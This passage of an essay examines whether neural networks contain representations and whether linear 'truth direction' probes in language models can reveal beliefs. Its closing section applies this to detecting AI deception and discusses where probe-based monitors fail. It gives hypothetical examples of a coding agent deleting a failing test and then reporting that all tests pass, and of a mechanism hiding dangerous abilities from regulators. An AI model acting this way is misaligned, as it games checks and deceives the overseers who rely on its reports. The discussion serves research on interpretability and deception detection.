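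In both the preprint and the journal version, an engineer can choose between computational phenomenology and neuro-representationalism depending on the process. Phenomenology would suit learning to drive or play chess, and neuro-representationalism would suit the perception of a wavelength of light. The preprint's position was therefore more tolerant than its title suggested. The journal version adds a sentence rejecting the idea that a network relies on operations on internal representations "for itself", which makes it firmer on that point.

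That addition is hard to reconcile with a free choice of framework. An engineer can choose how to describe a chess network, but that choice doesn't determine whether the network's predictions depend on an internal record of the board. If they do, describing its play as a habit leaves out something a person would need to know to repair the network.

### Beckmann's later view

In 2025, Beckmann and Queloz wrote about language models in very different terms. They describe what researchers have found by looking for representations in these models, and argue that the models form features, which they call "internal representations" and treat as functional counterparts of human concepts. The 2023 paper had said that looking for representations in the flow of a network's activations, within the cognitivist framework, repeats an old mistake about mental images.

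Beckmann and Queloz require a feature such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to respond to many descriptions and pictures of the bridge, and to reach its highest activations only for the bridge. They accept that a mere correlate could meet both requirements, since any system that compresses its data well will have states that vary with the sources of the data. They therefore also require, as Williams does, that the feature play a causal role and that the model exploit it in a way that explains the model's success. Steering is their evidence for the causal role, but it is weaker evidence for exploitation, because it made the model claim to be the bridge, which is not a success.

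Beckmann and Queloz also discuss a sceptic whose view is similar to Beckmann's in 2023. The sceptic argues that a climate model may contain no variable for jet streams, even though a trained classifier could find them in its output, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Perhaps the Othello network contains the board only in that sense. Beckmann and Queloz cite the linear probes and the interventions in reply, and add that the network's record of the board seems to be laid out like the board itself. When they reduced the probe directions for the 64 squares to two dimensions, neighbouring squares appeared next to each other in recognisable rows and columns.

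The evidence about layout is the weakest of the three. Beckmann and Queloz didn't test whether the network uses the layout. They report that Li and colleagues found a fainter version of it even with probes trained on random projections of the moves, so some of the pattern may come from the probing method. The intervention results don't have this problem, and they bear most directly on the old claim that representations exist only for the engineer.

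Beckmann and Queloz keep parts of the earlier position. They agree that superposition makes it practically impossible to match single units with single features, and that many features won't correspond to any human concept. They think that language models use crude shortcuts alongside more orderly mechanisms. They also stress that a model learns to distinguish two things only if the distinction helps it predict the next token, and they compare this with John Dewey's idea that the test of a concept is its consequences. This is close to the idea that learning is a search for a better grip.

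A person could consistently deny that networks contain Turing-machine symbols and affirm that they contain features with a use and a function. The absence of such symbols therefore doesn't show that literal talk of representation has little technical support. On his website, Beckmann now describes his philosophical work as drawing on mechanistic interpretability to study understanding in AI systems. His two co-authors from 2023 did not write the later paper, so it is evidence of a change in his views but not in theirs.

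## Literal, deflationary and plural readings

Even if some internal states of a network have a use and a function, as Beckmann and Queloz now hold, we can still ask what we gain by calling them representations rather than just reliable causes. The philosopher William Ramsey raised this question about cognitive science in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered* and called it the job-description challenge.

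### The job of a representation

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, explains that Ramsey separates the question of what gives a representation its content from the question of what makes a state function as a representation. To answer the second question, one has to describe a job that the state does inside the system, and the state's content has to matter to how it does that job. The job should resemble what maps, memories and compass needles do, since otherwise there would be no reason to call the state a representation, and it can't be so easy that almost everything does it.

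Ramsey thinks states that merely respond to something, which he compares to relay switches, fail this test. The immune system reacts reliably to infections, but we don't say that its job is to represent them. If responding were enough, the claim that thinking involves representations would be a "remarkably boring thesis", because it would mean only that particular conditions set off particular states.

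*Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a summary on the Brains Blog, lists two kinds of state that Ramsey accepts as representations. One is a part of an inner model, and the other is an intermediate result in a task that the system solves by dividing it into smaller tasks. He thought that connectionist theories relied on neither.

Later experiments make that verdict harder to apply to every network. The taxi network's record of intersections works more like a map than a relay. We can say that replacing one vector with another changes the next turn even if we treat the network's states only as causes, but saying that the vectors stand for intersections also explains why the new turn is usually legal at the new intersection and why the same procedure works for so many replacements. Many claims about language models, however, concern a single direction whose strength only rises and falls, which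 looks much more like a relay. Ramsey dismisses such states, but Ward cites Rupert (2018), who argues that detectors can be genuine representations when they are part of a cognitive system.

### Four ways to keep the word

Someone who rejects representations altogether does not need to answer Ramsey. Those who keep the word "representation" can read it literally, treat it as a gloss or an engineering label, or accept that it has several senses.

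On the literal reading, a system's states have contents, and those contents help explain its behaviour. When a fault in the XOR network kept the OR unit off, the network gave the wrong answer because, on this reading, that unit wrongly indicated that both inputs were off. This explains the error and predicts which correction will fix it. Orlandi (2026), in the book review *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents the best argument for this reading by asking why describing a system as computing something predicts its behaviour so well. A realist answers that the system's states really do have contents. The main difficulty is that the causal explanation may already be complete without mentioning contents. Once we know what causes each state, what each state does, and what usually occurs together in the environment, we can work out when the system will succeed.

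The philosopher Frances Egan builds a deflationary theory on that idea. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she argues that calling a state a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about, and that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. In her view, people attribute content for practical purposes, as a "gloss", or informal characterisation, of processes that a theory describes in causal terms.

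Egan accepts that the computation is real. In David Marr's theory of early vision, a mechanism takes in the light intensities at points in an image and outputs the rate at which intensity changes. The theorist pairs the mechanism's physical states with numbers so that the transitions between states follow this function. Egan calls these numbers mathematical contents. She counts the further claim that a state represents an edge as gloss. The mechanism helps the animal find edges because, in the animal's surroundings, intensity usually changes sharply at edges.

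In the XOR network, one kind of content can change while the other stays the same. Suppose someone connects the network's inputs to the two switches of a staircase light, which is on when exactly one switch is up. The output is then 1 when the light is on. In another house, someone connects an identical network to two smoke detectors in the same room, and an output of 1 usually means that one of them is faulty. Both networks compute the same function. On Egan's view, "the light is on" and "a detector is faulty" are descriptions that suit the two householders' purposes.

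Orlandi would say that the networks might really represent different things because they have different places in different systems, just as an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures. Orlandi also rejects Egan's argument from indeterminacy. Egan holds that theorists may say a frog's state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on what they want to explain. Orlandi replies that being unable to say exactly what a state represents doesn't show that it represents nothing. This seems right, but it leaves the realist with vaguer content than people usually claim.

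A commenter on Egan's post objected that theorists can't pick out a "prey-catching mechanism" without interpreting the frog. Egan answered that theorists do start from a capacity described in terms of content, but their explanation of it need not contain any content. Similarly, a doctor can start from a patient's complaint of tiredness and end with an explanation about iron in the blood.

On Egan's account, the gloss lets researchers sort a mechanism's runs into accurate and mistaken ones, and it connects the causal account to the ability they set out to explain. Content is therefore less optional than the word "gloss" can suggest. Heemskerk, in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, describes the gloss as "a way of marketing one's research", which is a smaller role than Egan gives it.

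A harder problem for her view is how to combine scepticism about content with realism about vehicles. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two "uneasy bedfellows". One reason for unease is that network researchers often find a vehicle by looking for its supposed content. The "truth direction" in a language model, for example, is whatever direction best separates true sentences from false ones. Researchers looking for a different content would have found a different direction.

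Landau and Keren's engineering sense is useful and avoids the dispute, but people rarely limit their claims to it. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to separate true from false sentences using a model's activations. Their result is about an encoding, but their title, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", attributes knowledge to the model's internal state.

A pluralist lets researchers use "representation" in several senses if they say which one they mean. *Use and usability* supports this by showing that the weaker concepts are useful too. Someone studying how efficiently a layer encodes its input would gain nothing by first settling whether the encoding can be wrong. But specifying the sense of a claim doesn't show that the claim is true in that sense. A pluralist who wants to explain errors still has to choose whether to treat content as literal or as a gloss.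 Ramsey also accepts several kinds of representation, but he wants to know what job they share.

### Representing for the network and for scientists

"Representation" also has a functional and a relational sense, which Duede (2023) distinguishes in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. In the functional sense, a representation is a state inside a system that affects the system's behaviour or helps it reach a goal. In the relational sense, a whole model represents a target, as a scale model represents a bridge.

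A trained network easily counts as a representation in the relational sense. If scientists interpret its inputs as the heights and weights of basketball players and its output as points per game, the network is a model of basketball players, regardless of what its hidden layers do.

Duede arranges models on a scale by how many of their parts correspond to something in the target, from fine-grained models, where most do, to highly idealised ones, where most don't. Physicists have modelled fluids with lattice gas automata, in which time passes in steps and everything happens on a two-dimensional grid. Such a model can reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, but anyone who took the grid for a fact about water would be misled. Duede thinks scientists are justified, at most, in treating deep networks as highly idealised models.

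Confusing the two senses makes the literal reading look easier than it is, as in this argument:

1. The network represents basketball players.
2. It therefore contains representations of facts about players.
3. Researchers only have to find out which hidden units represent which facts.

Step 1 is true because scientists interpret the inputs and outputs, but step 2 requires states that have a function in the network whether or not anyone interprets them. A printed table of heights, weights and scores could also serve as a model of the players, even though it has no inner workings.

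Duede finds a similar slide in materials research. In 2018 Jha and colleagues trained a network to predict a compound's formation enthalpy, the heat it takes in or gives off when it forms from its elements. The first layer's activations grouped elements much as the periodic table does, and later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. The team concluded that such networks can learn "essential domain knowledge" and compared their network with image networks that build complex features from simple ones.

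The grouping describes the network's activations. To show that the network uses it, the team could have altered an element's position in the grouping and checked whether the predicted enthalpy changed as expected. Even if it had, showing that the layers correspond to physical mechanisms in the material would require evidence from chemistry. Chemists could compare this grouping with the periodic table, but they have no such check when a network appears to reveal a mechanism that nobody knew about.

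Duede's scepticism is too broad in one respect. He argues that if every unit helps to represent everything, changing one weight alters what every unit contributes, so units are unlikely to have stable contents of their own. Researchers who later intervened on the taxi network and on language models found directions with quite specific effects. But these findings concern representation for the network, and they don't show that scientists can read a network as a fine-grained model of the world.

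### Probing for truth

Every reading has difficulty with the claim that a direction in a language model represents truth. True sentences can be about anything, so they share no subject or wording that a state could respond to. The proposed representation is also a single direction that isn't part of a larger map-like structure, so Ramsey would suspect it of being only a causal relay.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." For every statement, they recorded the activations h at the final full stop, where the model can have gathered information from the whole sentence. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations μ and fitted a vector w so that

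p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The vector w is the truth direction for that layer. If a layer had two units and w were (2, 1), a statement with centred activations (0.8, 0.4) would score 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. A statement with centred activations (−0.7, −0.6) would score −2, which gives a probability of 0.12.

Of the 1,594 statements about cities, 1,116 were used for training and the rest for testing. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round has an AUROC of 0.

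Negation was the first serious problem for such probes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, describes their earlier tests of Azaria and Mitchell's method. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added sentences containing "not", even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

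Poulis and colleagues found that a probe's performance on negated statements depends heavily on the layer. In their main model, the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements were almost perfect from layer 4, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. A natural explanation is that these layers encode whether the city and the country match. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both contain a matching pair, so a probe for matching would classify both as true. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

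On plain statements, "true" and "names a matching pair" always go together, as cows and grass did in the cow network's training photographs. A literalist who says that the early state represents truth has to say that the model misrepresents nearly every negated sentence at first and represents it correctly a few layers later. It is simpler to say that the early state correctly represents matching. A deflationist can accept either description but has a practical reason to prefer "matching", because it predicts where the probe will fail. On the engineering reading, the layer encodes whatever the probe extracts, so the question of error doesn't arise.

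Two studies are more favourable to the probes on negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggests that the language model matters more than the type of probe. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, which is a low bar. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negation had no effect on its probes' scores. Differences in layers might explain part of the disagreement, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested each model at one chosen layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of truth-related variation explained by a direction that ignores "not" rises from about a tenth at layer 7 to about a third at layer 12.

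But a probe can pass the negation test without being robust. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* also altered statements in other ways and measured how quickly scores fell as the wording became less predictable for the model. According to its subtitle, truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance".

Poulis and colleagues found another limit with counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. At layer 25, however, a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on statements about cities, which is hard to explain if the direction encodes only geography or only arithmetic.

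The researchers also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before each simple statement about cities. Probes trained with this question pointed in a direction almost perpendicular to those trained without it. With such instructions, probes trained on arithmetic generalized to simple facts even better than before. One possible reason is that the activations then also encode the model's upcoming answer, "yes" or "no". Asking whether the statement is *wrong* would help separate truth from a tendency to say yes.

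All four models in these experiments were small, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, and came from 2024 model families. Poulis and colleagues don't know whether larger models or models trained to reason step by step behave the same way. They also looked only at the last position in the prompt, so the models may encode truth elsewhere or in a form that linear probes miss.

### When would it be a belief?

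Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: what we read from the state is roughly consistent, stays the same when we rephrase a sentence, and extends to combinations of sentences.
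- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across different subjects.
- Use: the state helps to determine what the model does.

They think learning by predicting text doesn't prevent models from having beliefs. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people still track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce.

Accuracy is not enough because researchers can test it only on settled questions. On those, "true" picks out the same statements as "true and easy to check online" and "believed by most Westerners". Researchers can't use an unsettled claim such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" as a test item, although it would be interesting to know whether a model represents it as true.

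Coherence can be tested even when nobody knows the answer. For example, we don't know whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer shouldn't be confident of both "even" and "odd". Coherence alone is too weak a test, though, because the sentences true in some imaginary world are also consistent with one another.

By these standards, the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B are accurate about plain statements but incoherent about negated ones, so their state is not belief-like. The middle and later layers are more coherent. The evidence on uniformity is mixed, because the direction generalizes from single sums to cities but not from short lists to long ones. Some of those failures may occur because the model hasn't finished counting by the end of the sentence, and so has no belief for the probe to find. Poulis and colleagues argue that the 0.82 score shows the model can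 do the task, but they didn't check its answers.

They didn't test use either. Williams and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark (2024) did take steps to show that such directions affect a model's output appropriately. But a direction could affect the output without the model using it as a belief. Ward describes a "trigger" as a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour without representing anything, as when a nerve cell in the spine makes a muscle contract. If strengthening the direction only made the model write "True", it might be a trigger. The case for belief would be much stronger if it also made the model write "No" when asked whether the statement was mistaken, and draw further conclusions from the statement.

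### What follows for detecting deception

Many researchers want to find truth directions so that they can compare what a model believes with what it writes. Williams and colleagues set out what such a mismatch would have to show. On the standard philosophical definitions, deceiving means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and lying means asserting something that one doesn't believe. A model that writes a villain's dialogue produces false sentences without lying. A model can also deceive with a true statement. For example, a coding agent could delete the only failing test and then report that all remaining tests pass. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag this report, because the report is true.

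Probes for the truth of statements a model reads also differ from probes for the correctness of its own answers. Poulis and colleagues studied the first kind, so their results don't directly measure how well anyone can detect a model lying. They also mention a 2023 study by Kevin Liu and colleagues, which found that when probes and outputs disagree, the probes are often better calibrated on questions where the output is uncertain. A mismatch can therefore reflect uncertainty rather than a lie.

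The conclusions people want to draw need different kinds of support:

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A person should review this answer | A signal with known error rates on similar answers |
| The signal will also work in a new setting | Tests there, or a causal explanation of why it should |
| Changing this state will make answers more accurate | An intervention that has this effect |
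| The model's own state represents its answer as false, whatever our interests | Literal content |
| The model lied | A belief that the answer is false, or at least no belief that it is true, and an assertion |
| The model deceived someone | An intention to cause a false belief, and success in causing it |

A company that only wants to choose answers for review can ignore whether the state behind a signal has content, because the signal would flag the same answers either way. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive and that a signal flags 90 of them, along with 5 per cent of the other 9,900. Reviewers then receive 585 answers, of which about 15 per cent are deceptive. Whether that is worth their time depends on how much harm a missed deception would do.

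Deciding whether to trust the signal is harder in new settings, because nobody knows its error rates there. The early-layer probes went from nearly perfect to nearly always wrong when a sentence contained "not". Even so, the decision doesn't depend on who is right about content. A state that really represents truth should go on tracking it, but the evidence that a state has this content would consist of the same tests and interventions that a deflationist could use to predict the signal's behaviour.

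The accusation that a model lied depends on how we read "representation". The engineering sense can't support it, because an encoding in that sense isn't a belief. A literalist needs evidence that the model's state has the right content and plays the role of a belief. On Egan's deflationary view, ordinary talk about people's beliefs is a gloss too. Orlandi explains this by comparison with temperature. When we say that something is at 20°C, we use a number to locate a physical property, without implying that the object contains the number. A deflationist could therefore say that a model lied in much the same sense that a person did, provided that attributing beliefs and assertions to the model helps to explain what it does. But a deflationist can't say that the model's state represented the answer as false independently of anyone's explanatory purposes.

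One could also define deception by its effects, so that a model deceives whenever it persistently misleads people in predictable ways. Williams and colleagues point out that this definition leaves less reason to look inside the model, since its behaviour would be enough to show whether it deceives.

Even after correctly finding concealment, developers would have to decide whether to remove the mechanism behind it. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and one withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. A detector might flag all three, but Williams and colleagues would remove only the first.
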